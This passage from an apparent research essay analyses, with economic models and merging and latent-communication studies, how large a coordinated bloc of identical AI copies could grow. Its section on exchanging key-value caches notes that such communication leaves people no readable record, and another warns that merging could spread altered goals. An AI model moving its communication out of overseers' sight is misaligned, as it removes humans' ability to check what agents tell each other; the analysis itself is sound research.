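Copies' biggest advantage is the form in which they can share local knowledge. Hayek claimed that local facts can't enter statistics, not that nobody can express them. A copy can send photographs of the shed and the whole correspondence with the driver instead of reducing the cement to a number, and the receiving copy will read them much as the sender did. Copies can also acquire knowledge they can't state, which is harder to share. After ten thousand deliveries at one warehouse, a copy may have learned to predict which ones will be late without being able to explain how.

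Agents who share goals would still benefit from something like prices. Hayek noted that even a single mind with all the data would not rework its whole plan after every small change. It would give each scarce resource a number reflecting its importance and adjust to those numbers. A bloc of copies could use internal prices like these, and no copy would have a reason to misstate them.

### The cost of computing a plan

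Hayek's essay was part of a longer dispute. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that without private owners, machines and materials would have no genuine prices, so a planner couldn't allocate them efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself.

A board that had all the facts would still have to compute a plan from them. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long that would take in the simplest kind of economy, where twice the inputs always give twice the output. The best methods with a guarantee need a number of steps that grows like *n*³·⁵, where *n* is the number of quantities the plan has to fix, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and Shalizi generously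 supposed that a computer could plan 12 million quantities in one second. But a plan also has to account for location, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to a buyer in Moscow. Distinguishing a thousand places makes the problem a thousand times larger, and the plan then takes about a thousand years to compute. As far as anyone knows, finding the best prices is just as hard as finding the best plan. The estimate is a worst case, and faster computers would shorten it. A planner could also split the economy into many small problems and ignore most of the links between them, but Shalizi observed that each processor would then be "something very much like a firm". The estimate doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it applies to a bloc as well. The bloc's only advantage would be avoiding the false reports that managers send to planners, for which Shalizi knew no good mathematical remedy.

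### When AI makes local knowledge portable

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether Hayek's conclusion still holds if AI can write down local knowledge and process far more of it. They build on the property-rights theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore, in which ownership matters because it rewards effort that no contract can specify. In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers, who can each put effort into learning what their neighbourhood likes to eat. The three parties later divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they might have joined. A manager who could run the café alone gets more under this rule than one who couldn't, so a manager earns more from effort by owning the café.

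Two numbers decide who should own the cafés. The first, λ, measures how much more a manager's effort yields when headquarters directs the cafés together, so that 1.5 means half as much again. The other, α, is the share of that effort's yield that the manager could realise without headquarters. Leaving out what is the same either way, a manager's return on effort is λ/6 if headquarters owns everything and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers own their cafés. Central ownership therefore gives the managers a better return when

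λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it is the owner, so central ownership is certain to be better above this level and can be better below it. If the managers could realise a fifth of the yield on their own, joint direction that raised the yield by more than 60% would be enough.

In the model, local knowledge is an asset. An oven earns nothing for anyone who doesn't know what the neighbourhood buys. If the manager can't transfer that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing by owning the oven, and the manager has less reason to make an effort when headquarters owns it, so the managers should own the cafés. AI changes this by turning local knowledge into data. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, sales records at Walmart's headquarters can now reveal what only a shopkeeper used to know, such as a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. Once headquarters can own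 the knowledge along with the oven, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

AI also increases how much headquarters can process. If there are *N* cafés and headquarters can handle only *K* of them, central ownership is better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For a hundred cafés with α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle ten of them, and about 1.2 if it can handle them all. The authors expect longer context windows, faster computation and better document retrieval to keep raising *K*.

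Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used headquarters software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 a central system was generating each store's orders. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses fell from about half of American retail sales and employment to about a third. The two company histories suggest that decisions move to headquarters when local facts become easy to transmit, but they involve ordinary software and human staff, so they can't show how far AI would take the process.

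The model makes some strong assumptions. Joint direction multiplies the yield by the same λ whichever cafés it combines and however many there are. Two managers can't cooperate without headquarters, which rules out the direct dealing that Hayek thought markets were good at. The model also assumes that moving knowledge takes almost no resources once AI has written it down, whereas Liu's experiments suggest that making context usable takes substantial resources even for small jobs. The paper names forces that work against centralization, including rare situations with little data, delays, and laws that require a human decision. It predicts that these will cover a shrinking share of the economy if processing and transmission improve by orders of magnitude.

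Most of the model does not apply to copies, since they would work as hard on an asset whoever owned it. Only *K*, the amount one centre can process, still applies, and it is an information cost.

### Merging what copies have learned

*K* would matter less if a centre could absorb knowledge without reading it. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel's central copy learns from the others through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. The LessWrong essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* goes further. It starts from the premise that economics describes minds that can't share their internal states. It argues that an AI that had mastered contract law could pass on the relevant weights "like copying a file", and that a group of such AIs would need prices and contracts no more than the two halves of a brain do.

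If one copy of a model has learned contract law and another has learned protein folding, overwriting the second copy's weights with the first's erases the protein folding skill. To get both skills into one model, engineers have to combine the two sets of weights, which they call model merging.

Fine-tuning, the extra training that produces a specialist, moves a model's weights from a common starting point θ₀ to θ₀ + τ, where τ is the list of changes. The average of *k* specialists is then

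θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₖ)/*k*

so each specialist's changes survive at only 1/*k* of their strength. Engineers can instead add up the changes without dividing, but where two specialists have changed the same weight, the changes may cancel out or overshoot.

Copies start with an advantage in pooling what they learn. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay within one connected region of good parameter values, so a point between two of them often works as well. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that very different training settings can push the models into separate regions, in which case their average performs badly. Performance also falls when many models with varied tasks are merged. A single owner could standardise the training settings but hardly the tasks, since their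 variety was the reason for having specialists.

In *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026), seven specialists, each tuned for one language task, averaged 82 out of 100 on their own tasks. A model made by averaging their weights scored 56. On one task, judging whether a sentence follows from another, it scored 45, below the 53 that the original model scored before any special training. Adding up the specialists' changes instead gave 70, and one of the more elaborate methods reached 81. So a bloc with seven specialists and a well-chosen method would lose very little by merging them.

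It is much less clear what happens with thousands. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the error of a merged model to the formula

*L* + *A*/(*k* + *b*)

where *k* is the number of specialists, *L* is the error that no amount of merging removes, and *A* and *b* are constants. Within a single subject such as algebra, most of the improvement came from the first five or six specialists. If *b* were 1, for example, five specialists would bring two-thirds of the improvement over one specialist that an unlimited number could bring. The improvement may flatten partly because specialists in one subject have learned much the same things. But specialists in different subjects interfere with each other more, so variety doesn't offer an easy way out.

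*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether merging a mixed set of separately tuned models gives a better general model, and found limited gains. Earlier work it describes found that merged models keep much of each specialist's skill but don't surpass it. One model that does seven jobs nearly as well as seven specialists is useful and much easier to maintain, but it is far from the perfect transfer among millions of copies that Patel imagines. He is describing future systems, so these results don't refute his forecast, but they give it little support.

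Readers of *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* raised a problem that the merging experiments did not settle. One reader suggested that copies that learn on the job by changing their weights may become incompatible, and could then share a skill only by cloning the copy that has it. Another noted that one copy's context can be pasted into another's, but "eventually the receiving window is full". The essayist answered that a summary is usually enough, and that most jobs require little specific knowledge, because people become competent at most jobs within three years and much of what they learn is general skill. They disagreed about whether important new contexts appear faster than one model can learn them. The reader guessed that they always will, and the essayist doubted this for ordinary jobs.

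### Exchanging internal representations

Engineers can also pass on a copy's working state without changing the weights. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each word, at every layer of its network, in a key–value cache. Normally one agent writes its conclusions as text, and the next agent builds its own cache by reading that text. In latent communication, the receiver gets the sender's cache directly, placed in front of its own.

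Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether receivers use what the caches contain. In one test, the sender saw four pairings of nonsense words, and the receiver had to answer a question about them, with four options, without having seen them. With the model Qwen3-8B, receivers answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had seen pairings that didn't bear on the question, receivers got 23 to 25% right, which is about chance. When receivers were given the cache from a different question, about 64% of their answers matched that other question, so they were relying on the wrong facts.

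The exchange sometimes lost information, even when identical copies were passing on only four short facts. With another model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, receivers scored 84 to 86%, although the same model got at least 499 out of 500 when the pairings were in its own prompt. Cheng and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the relay.

On ordinary benchmarks, the receiver could have solved the problem alone, and the content of the cache hardly mattered. The developers of LatentMAS, one of the systems tested, had reported a 2.8% gain over agents that exchange text. In most of their tests on mathematics, science and medical questions, Cheng and colleagues found that a cache from the wrong question did as well as the right one, to within 2.8 points. On the medical questions, a cache filled with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points and a cache from another question lowered it by 0.4, so receivers needed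 a well-formed cache but not the one for their question. Direct exchange therefore seems to help when copies know different things, which is also when a bloc would most want it.

How much of the private information was passed on in the test depended on the system's design. LatentMAS passed on nearly all the private facts, and KVComm, which sends only some layers of the cache, passed on some of them. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the facts with C2C, which translates one model's cache for a different model.

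Latent communication leaves people no readable record of what the agents told each other, which makes honest mistakes harder to catch. The sender and receiver also need compatible weights, so a copy that changes its weights to learn from local experience may lose the ability to exchange caches with other copies. How much its weights can change before this happens is an open question, since the C2C failure involved two different models rather than one model with two histories.

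A cache is also much larger than the text it encodes. In *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), sending only selected parts of the internal state largely preserved performance on tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding. This reduces the amount of data sent, but the message still takes up room in the receiver's limited context.

### How fast knowledge goes stale

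Copies would need few resources to pool their local knowledge if they had to do it only once, but knowledge goes out of date. Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue in *The Headless Firm* that how quickly it does so helps determine the size of firms. They accept that, in Williamson's model of hierarchy, AI should make firms larger, because less gets lost between layers and each manager can direct more people. They expect this to happen in logistics and manufacturing, where knowledge is fairly stable. In law, medicine and software, a firm has to keep rewriting its internal tools, and they think the cost rises faster than the firm's size. An outside specialist can spread the cost of following new regulations over hundreds of clients. They predict that these fields will break up into small specialists connected by a few large platforms.

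Their cost model describes when a break-up is affordable. If every supplier needs its own connection to every other, the number of connections to maintain grows as fast as Dai's pairs of people. If they all use one shared protocol, each supplier needs only one. Somebody also has to check the results, and for a task that involves *k* suppliers the check costs

*b*·*k*^γ + *d*·*q*·*k*²

The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's own work, which grows slowly (γ below one) if the same tests work for many suppliers. The second is the cost of making the suppliers' results agree, where *q* measures how closely those results depend on each other. If *b* and *d* are 1, γ is 0.5 and *k* is 16, checking each supplier's work costs 4 and making the results agree costs 256*q*, so the second cost is larger once *q* passes about 0.016. Klein and Wieczorek therefore don't expect work such as settling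 bank transactions to be split among separate suppliers.

They disclose that they founded a company that builds infrastructure for such agents, and so far they offer predictions and a few anecdotes but no data. The formula has no term for knowledge going stale, so that part of the theory rests on verbal argument.

Much of the verbal argument is unpersuasive when applied to a bloc. One copy can follow new regulations for hundreds of the bloc's divisions, just as an outside specialist does for hundreds of clients. Divisions can update their tools on their own schedules, and nobody's career suffers when the bloc closes a bad division. The remaining reason is that general models may improve faster than any one firm can tune its own, so a bloc whose model fell behind would have to retrain it or buy outside help.

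Staleness still affects where a bloc should make its decisions. Suppose facts expire at random after an average life *L*, and the centre takes a time *d* to collect a fact, decide and reply. The chance that the fact still holds when the reply arrives is e^(−*d*/*L*). If the centre takes an hour, the chance is 96% for facts that last a day on average, 37% for facts that last an hour, and about one in 400 for facts that last ten minutes. Suppose also that a central decision is worth 20% more than a local one if the fact still holds, and nothing if it doesn't. The centre should then decide only when

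1.2 × e^(−*d*/*L*) > 1

which means that the fact must last, on average, at least 5.5 times as long as the centre takes. Copies that replied in a minute instead of an hour would lower the required life from five and a half hours to five and a half minutes. A bloc of fast copies would therefore centralise a good deal more than a human firm, and would still leave the shortest-lived facts to the copy on the spot.

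### Large blocs with local decisions

Because knowledge is scattered, Hayek wanted the people who have it to make the decisions. He also wanted those people to be separate actors in a market, because only individuals know how much their own ends matter to them, and because prices give them a reason to act as well as information. Copies already agree about ends and need no such incentive. A bloc of copies can therefore leave most decisions to those on the spot, stepping in selectively, without having to shrink, so scattered knowledge limits how many of its decisions follow one plan rather than how many members it has.

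Limited reading capacity makes it harder for copies to revise a plan together than to share one. If a centre sends a one-page plan to a million copies, each copy reads one page, but if every copy sends back a one-page reply, the centre has a million pages to read. So even with perfect links, the relief agency's warehouses might plan next month's orders as a single effective actor and still react separately to a closed bridge.

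People outside a bloc hold some of the knowledge it needs. Customers know what they would pay and rivals know their own plans, and the copies' trust in each other gives neither group a reason to share this information.

Local learning could also shrink the bloc if it changed the copies' goals. Hanson's worry about drift applies most to copies that learn through changes to their weights, and merging could spread a changed goal along with a new skill. The merging experiments score models on tasks such as algebra and sentence comparison, and a good score on those would not show whether a model's goals had changed.

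## Mathematical models of teams that share one goal

Dai and Shah agreed that copies of one model would face information costs, but neither had a way to calculate how large a group those costs allow. Economists have had one since the 1950s in team theory, the mathematics of groups whose members want the same result but know different things. Team theory leaves out cheating, pay and persuasion, so any limit on group size that follows from it should apply to the copies too.

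### What a team is

In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), the economist Jacob Marschak presented team theory as a first, simplified step towards a science of organisations. He and Roy Radner developed it in *Team Decision Problems* (1955), a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1962, and in the book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972).

A team problem starts with uncertain facts and their probabilities. An information structure specifies what each member will know in every possible situation. A decision rule specifies what a member will do for each thing it might know. The team chooses everyone's rules together, before anyone has seen anything, to maximize the average payoff. The value of a message is how much it raises the best achievable average payoff, and the message is worth sending if that value exceeds its cost.

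*Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) describes a hypothetical systems engineer who has to run many factories with computers and communication channels of limited capacity. The engineer programs every machine to maximise the output of the whole system. This is close to a literal description of a bloc of identical AI agents.

### One crane and many copies

Suppose several copies of an agent each run a building site and share one crane. Each morning, each site needs the crane with probability one half, independently of the others. The crane is worth 10 at a site that needs it and nothing at a site that doesn't. If two copies claim it at once, the team gains nothing that morning.

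If the copies can't exchange messages, they can do no better than to agree beforehand that only one of them, say copy 1, may claim the crane. This earns 10 × ½ = 5 on average. Letting copy 2 claim it too earns the same, because the mornings when only copy 2 needs it make up for the clashes. With a third claimant, the average falls to 3.75.

Now let one copy act as coordinator. The others report to it whether they need the crane, at a cost of 0.5 per report, and it gives the crane to a site that does. Its reply costs nothing. If *n* copies take part, including the coordinator, the crane goes to waste only when none of them needs it, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The net value is

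10(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) − 0.5(*n* − 1)

The expected value of the crane minus the cost of consulting is 7.0 for two copies, 7.75 for three, 7.875 for four and 7.69 for five. The fourth copy adds 0.625 to the expected value of the crane and costs 0.5, while the fifth adds only 0.31 at the same cost. So the coordinator should consult three other copies, for a total of four.

Information costs limit how many copies the coordinator consults about one decision, but the bloc can be much larger than four. A million other copies can follow the rule "leave the crane alone unless told otherwise" at no information cost. If they have cranes of their own, they can form other groups of four.

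This limit rises slowly as the cost of a report falls, because each additional copy is half as likely as the one before to make a difference. If each report costs a tenth as much, the coordinator should consult seven copies, and if it costs a hundredth as much, ten.

Changing the procedure can matter much more than lowering the price of each question. Suppose the coordinator checks its own site and then asks the other copies one at a time, stopping at the first that needs the crane. Each question has an even chance of finding a use worth 10, so asking is always better than giving up. On average the coordinator asks no more than one question, because half the time it needs the crane itself, and when it does ask, the first copy says yes half the time. The net value is 9.5 − 9 × 2⁻ⁿ, which keeps rising with *n* towards 9.5, so there is no longer a best number of copies. The drawback is delay,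 since on an unlucky morning the coordinator may have to wait for ten answers in a row.

Asking copies in turn works badly if few of them have anything useful to say. If only one site in a hundred needs the crane, each question lowers the payoff by 0.5 and raises it by at most 0.1 on average. It is then better for copies to report only when they need the crane, so that silence means no. A coordinator who listens to 299 copies then receives about three reports on an average morning and earns about 8.

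| Procedure | Half the sites need the crane | One site in a hundred needs it |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5.0, with one copy allowed to claim | 3.7, with about a hundred allowed to claim |
| Everyone consulted reports | 7.9, with four copies | Not worth using |
| Coordinator asks one at a time | Up to 9.5, with no limit on copies | Not worth using |
| Copies report only if they need it | 8.7, with five copies | 8.0, with 299 copies |

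In the first column, the best number of copies ranges from four to unlimited depending on the procedure, even though the copies, the crane and the cost of a message stay the same. Anyone who claims that coordination costs cap an actor at some size therefore has to specify the procedure. They should also consider whether a better one exists, since copies can switch procedures without anyone losing a job or a title.

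### Rules agreed beforehand

Identical copies can have trouble following even the simplest rule, that copy 1 may claim the crane, because each has to know whether it is copy 1. If they have no serial numbers and reason in exactly the same way, they will all claim the crane or all hold back unless they choose at random. The best they can do is for each copy in need to claim it with probability 2/*n*. Two copies still earn 5 this way, but a hundred earn only 3.7. Sharing a goal doesn't distinguish the copies, but engineers can avoid the loss by giving each one a number when they start it.

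Kenneth Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, worked out how well a fixed rule can perform in a more complex case. He noted that economists had usually looked for procedures that use few messages but still reach a perfect allocation. That makes sense only if information costs too little to justify any loss of output. Team theory instead fixes what the members can communicate and looks for the best rules under that restriction.

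In Arrow's example, each manager holds a different material and knows only how much of it he has. One unit of the joint product takes one unit of every material, so the scarcest material sets the output, and any excess that the others send is wasted. Whatever a manager keeps back has a smaller value in another use. Arrow proved that the best rule has the same simple form for everyone: send all you have up to a fixed ceiling, and keep the rest. The ceiling is the amount *x* at which

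P(every manager has more than *x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ P(manager *i* has more than *x*)

where *w*ᵢ is the value of a unit of material *i* in its other use. The left side is the chance that one more unit from everybody would turn into product, and the right side is what the managers expect to give up by sending it.

For instance, suppose two managers each have between 0 and 100 tonnes, with every amount equally likely, and the product sells for 1 and each leftover tonne for 0.25. They can expect 25 if they make none of the product and 33.3 if they send everything. The best ceiling is 50 tonnes, which raises the expected income to 35.4. If each knew how much the other had, they could expect 41.7, so they should exchange figures only if doing so costs less than 6.3.

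With ten managers and a leftover value of 0.05 per tonne, making none of the product still brings 25. The ceiling falls to about 7 tonnes and brings 26.6, compared with 29.5 under complete information. The fixed rule therefore captures 36% of the possible gain, down from 62% with two managers. When a product needs every part, a larger team is more likely to include someone who is short, so a fixed rule has to be more cautious.

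Arrow also considered a version between silence and full reports, in which each manager sends the centre a rough signal of his supply and the centre sends back a new ceiling. More accurate signals bring a higher payoff and presumably cost more. He called choosing how much to transmit an important but difficult problem.

### Sharing a stock among very many

Large teams do much better when their members draw on a shared resource. In Groves and Radner's model, a resource manager divides a scarce input among *n* enterprises. Each enterprise manager also makes a local decision, such as which technique to use, and knows things about his own plant that nobody else does. Groves and Radner compare four arrangements, in which the managers send nothing, exchange one price and one set of demands, send the resource manager everything they know, or all learn everything.

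A single exchange of a price and demands is as good as sending the centre everything the managers know. Letting every manager know everything is slightly better, but the difference stays below a fixed amount however many enterprises there are, while the total value of communication keeps growing. The share of that value lost by using the single exchange therefore shrinks towards zero as enterprises are added. The proof uses quadratic production functions, in which output rises and then falls along a smooth curve, but approximate versions reportedly hold more widely.

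Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, found that when a resource manager has full information and the conditions at each process are independent draws from the same distribution, telling the process managers about each other's conditions adds almost no value per process once the team is large. Groves and Hart (1982), in *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, studied a procedure in which each firm sends one demand, calculated from local information only, and receives exactly that amount until the stock runs out. With well-chosen demands, output per firm approaches the best that any procedure could achieve as the number of firms grows.

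These results work by averaging. Suppose each copy needs either nothing or 2 tonnes of cement, with equal probability, and the stock holds 1 tonne per copy. A hundred copies with 100 tonnes will fall short by about 4 tonnes on average, or 4% of the stock. Ten thousand copies with 10,000 tonnes will fall short by about 40 tonnes, or 0.4%. The group's total need becomes more predictable relative to its size as the group grows, so a larger group needs less information about each member. Dai's argument about pairs of people suggests the opposite, because every newcomer adds to the communication.

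Averaging fails if the copies' needs rise and fall together. A cold week raises the demand for fuel everywhere, and if every warehouse orders a bit more, they will overdraw the stock however many of them there are. Broadcasting the weather forecast once could fix this, though each copy would have to read a page. The results also concern output per process, and a loss that is negligible per process can add up to a large total.

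Groves and Radner also found that the best rules for the enterprise managers don't maximise their enterprises' profits at any price that is the same for all. Managers paid by profit would therefore need a more complicated scheme, such as quantity discounts, before they would follow the rules, while copies would follow them without one.

### Managers with one goal and too little time

John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *A Theory of Hierarchies Based on Limited Managerial Attention*, modeled a firm whose managers are loyal but can't attend to everything. Managers higher up set targets for those below, who divide the work among their own subordinates. Together, managers who study different parts of the firm can use more information than one manager could absorb. But coordination gets worse, because no one who divides the work has seen all the details.

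A made-up example shows the size of the two effects. Four workshops must make 8 units between them. Making *x* units costs a workshop *x*²/2 + *cx*, where *c* is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Splitting the work equally costs 24 on average. One manager with time to study only two workshops can save an average of 0.75 by shifting work towards the cheaper ones. Two such managers, each studying one pair and dividing that pair's 4 units, can save 1.0 together. A manager who could study all four would save 1.5.

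The missing 0.5 comes from moving work between the pairs. A manager above the other two can recover it by learning the average *c* of each pair and setting the pairs' targets accordingly. He needs only two numbers instead of four because the managers below him handle the rest. In a firm of a thousand workshops in groups of ten, the group managers alone would save 450 out of a possible 499.5. The top layer would add the last 10%, so it is worth having only if collecting the hundred averages costs less than it adds.

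The managers in this example are effectively identical, yet the firm still needs a hierarchy. The firm also has no natural size, because adding another ten workshops with their own manager would save as much as the last ten did. Geanakoplos and Milgrom's assumption about attention explains why one manager can't do everything, but it doesn't imply a limit on the number of managers.

### Specialists and the cost of fitting them together

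Team size has a limit if coordination costs rise faster than the benefits of adding people. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, 1992) centres on this idea. Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits specialisation, since a village can't keep a full-time wig-maker busy. Becker and Murphy think the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit.

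In their model a team divides the tasks that go into one product. With more members, each can spend longer on a narrower range of tasks and get better at them. Output per member is

*Bn*ᵃ − *cn*ᵇ

where *n* is the size of the team, *B* grows with the general knowledge available, *a* measures the gain from specialising, and *c* and *b* describe the cost of coordination. If *b* is greater than *a*, the best team size is

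*n*\* = (*aB* / *bc*)^(1/(*b* − *a*))

When *B* is 10, *a* is 0.5, and *b* and *c* are 1, the best team has 25 members and each produces 25, compared with 9 for a person working alone. More knowledge leads to larger teams because it makes specialising more rewarding.

Becker and Murphy put several costs into *c*, including shirking, hold-up and breakdowns in communication. Copies would avoid the first two. If that halved *c*, the best team size in the example would grow from 25 to 100, and if it cut *c* to a tenth, to 2,500. The remaining information costs, even if small, would therefore still set a finite limit, though a much higher one than for humans. The limit would disappear only if the exponents changed so that coordination costs grew no faster with team size than the gains from specialising.

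Copying also lowers the gain from dividing the work further, because each copy can have many skills. In the model, people specialise because each has limited time to learn, and a surgeon can't copy her skills to a colleague. A bloc can train one copy as a surgeon and start a thousand more from the same file. If *a* fell from 0.5 to 0.25 while the coordination cost stayed the same, the best team would shrink from 25 to about three. Lower coordination costs and easier learning therefore push team size in opposite directions, and nobody has the numbers for AI agents needed to work out from the model which effect is stronger.

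*n*\* is the size of a team that makes one product. The specialists in Becker and Murphy's model may work in a single company or trade with each other, and a bloc could run any number of such teams.

### Acting together or adapting locally

A large organisation also has to decide how uniform to be. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, model a firm with two divisions, each with a manager who knows local conditions. Regional managers of a multinational, for example, might each know what customers in their region like. A common design is cheaper to make, and a local one sells better. If the best design for region 1 is θ₁ and it chooses *d*₁, its loss is

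(*d*₁ − θ₁)² + δ(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

The first term is the loss from ignoring local taste, and the second is the loss from differing from the other region. δ measures how much matching matters.

In the paper, each manager cares more about his own division than about the other, so he exaggerates. A manager whose customers want a slightly larger car will claim that they want a much larger one, because he expects headquarters to compromise. If he gives his own division's profit a weight of 60% and δ is 1, about 3.6% of the variation in local conditions is lost in what he tells headquarters and about 6.4% in what he tells the other manager. As matching becomes more important, the managers exaggerate more to headquarters and less to each other, since both want to avoid a mismatch. For this reason, letting the managers decide can be better than centralisation even when matching matters a great deal.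 If the weight is above 50% but below about 61%, letting them decide is better for any finite δ above zero. The paper cites General Motors, where Alfred Sloan set up a committee in 1923 in which engineers from the divisions exchanged ideas without giving up control of their own work.

For copies, the weight is 50%, since each cares equally about both divisions. The managers then report truthfully, and it makes no difference whether they or headquarters decide. But some of the loss remains. If *V* is the sum of the variances of θ₁ and θ₂, the average loss with perfect communication is

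2δ/(1 + 4δ) × *V*

This loss comes from serving two places that differ, and neither loyalty nor communication can remove it. It is 0.4*V* at δ = 1. As matching comes to outweigh everything else, the loss rises towards half of *V*, because both regions end up with the average of what they want.

Alonso and colleagues assume that messages cost nothing to send. Their decision rules imply that if the copies can't communicate at all, each should choose θ/(1 + 2δ), where θ is measured from its average value. Each copy should respond only partly to its local conditions because the other copy can't see them. The loss is then 2δ/(1 + 2δ) × *V*, and the difference between this and the loss with free messages is the most that communication can be worth.

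| Importance of matching (δ) | Loss without messages | Loss with perfect messages | Most that messages can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17*V* | 0.14*V* | 0.02*V* |
| 1 | 0.67*V* | 0.40*V* | 0.27*V* |
| 10 | 0.95*V* | 0.49*V* | 0.46*V* |

When the copies' actions barely need to match, a group does nearly as well if each copy applies a rule on its own, so there is little reason to add communication. When matching matters a lot, the group's loss without communication is almost twice its loss with perfect communication.

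In this model, local decisions do better than central ones when messages are honest but imperfect, for example because the copies have to summarise. This holds at every finite value of δ above zero if goals are shared and messages are equally good in both cases. A copy that decides locally uses its own facts in full, and the summary affects only what it knows about the other region. If summaries lose a tenth of the variation and δ = 1, a headquarters that decides for both regions has an average loss of 0.46*V*, while two copies that swap summaries and then decide for themselves have a loss of 0.43*V*.

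However, having only two regions favours direct exchange. If a thousand copies all sent each other summaries, they would send 999,000 messages, whereas a headquarters would receive a thousand reports and send a thousand orders. With many divisions, the saving in messages can outweigh the information lost in the summaries. Radner's later paper *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993) adds time to this kind of calculation, counting both the processors that combine the reports and the delay before a decision.

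### Finding the best plan

So far the best rules have been easy to find because the examples are small or have a convenient form. In general, finding them is extremely hard, even when the members agree on everything and somebody knows all the probabilities.

Finding the best plan for such a team is hard because there are so many possible plans. A copy that may face any of 20 situations, with two possible actions in each, has 2²⁰ possible rules, about a million. Ten such copies have 2²⁰⁰ possible joint plans, more than 10⁶⁰. The planner can't choose each copy's rule separately, because how well a rule works depends on what the other copies do. If the copies act repeatedly, each rule must also cover every history the copy might have seen. Ten yes-or-no observations, with an action after each, give 2,046 possible histories and therefore 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible rules for one copy.

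A problem with a huge number of possible solutions can still be easy if there is a shortcut. In *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis (1986) examined this question for a famous puzzle with only two controllers. One sees the state of a system exactly but is penalized for changing it, while the other can change it without penalty but sees it through noise. They showed that a whole-number version of the puzzle is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a large family of problems, including many in scheduling and routing, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved that the basic team problem, in which every member acts once, is in general at least as hard as the problems in this family.

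In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues (2002) proved that finding the best joint plan for a team that acts over many steps is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. This means that any method that always finds the best plan must sometimes take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, a result that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. If the agents could freely share all their observations at every step, they would face the problem of a single agent, which is easier though often still hard. Much of the extra difficulty therefore comes from the agents having different information, and sharing a goal doesn't reduce it.

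These results concern the worst case and exactly optimal plans, but a bloc doesn't need to solve the worst case or find the optimal plan. Some kinds of problem are also easier to solve. Radner showed that if the uncertain quantities are normally distributed and the costs are quadratic, the best rules are linear, so each member responds in proportion to what it observes. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (1959) showed that linear programming can solve cases in which the payoff is piecewise linear. In Arrow's example, finding a whole set of rules reduced to finding one ceiling. Discarding observations that don't affect the decision also helps. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes compressed observations that are as good as the originals for choosing the best action, and notes that without such compression even modest problems are intractable.

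Planners can also settle for a good plan. A natural method is to improve one member's rule while the others stay fixed, then move to the next, and stop when no single change helps. This can get stuck on a worse plan than necessary. Suppose two copies share the crane and can't talk, and copy A needs it 60% of the time and copy B 90%. If only A may claim it, the pair earns 6. Allowing B to claim it too lowers this to 4.2 because of clashes, and stopping A without allowing B lowers it to zero. No single change helps, but letting only B claim it would earn 9. This is one of Dai's "suboptimal Nash equilibria" between agents who agree completely. Considering both rules together avoids it, which is easy for two copies and one crane but hard for a large firm.

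Human organisations use plans that are far from optimal. In *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory* (1974), sixty business and government executives recommended an information system for an imaginary sugar plantation. Few of them made any calculations, and only 10% chose the best design. The others relied on rules of thumb that were inefficient and sometimes contradicted each other. Rules of thumb like these are the fair comparison for a bloc, which doesn't need to solve a NEXP-complete problem to beat them. Engineers can also let the agents learn their rules by practice. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) does this by training language models on the quality of a team's final decision.

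Another advantage of copies is that once a planner has used a lot of computing power to find a good set of rules, it can give the whole set to every copy without having to retrain or persuade any of them. The computing used for planning is then spread over every copy and every use of the rules. But the rules cover only the situations that the planner thought of and gave a probability to. When something else happens, the copies have to communicate and plan again, and the time this takes matters as much as the resources it uses.

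## Delay, and the cost of reaching agreement

Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass fibre, so a message from one copy to another on the opposite side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away, takes at least 0.1 seconds to arrive. Better equipment can't shorten this delay by much, because light is only about 50% faster in empty space.

The faster a copy thinks, the more thinking it does while a message is in transit. A copy running a thousand times as fast as a human brain does 100 seconds' worth of human thinking in the 0.1 seconds its message takes to cross the Earth.

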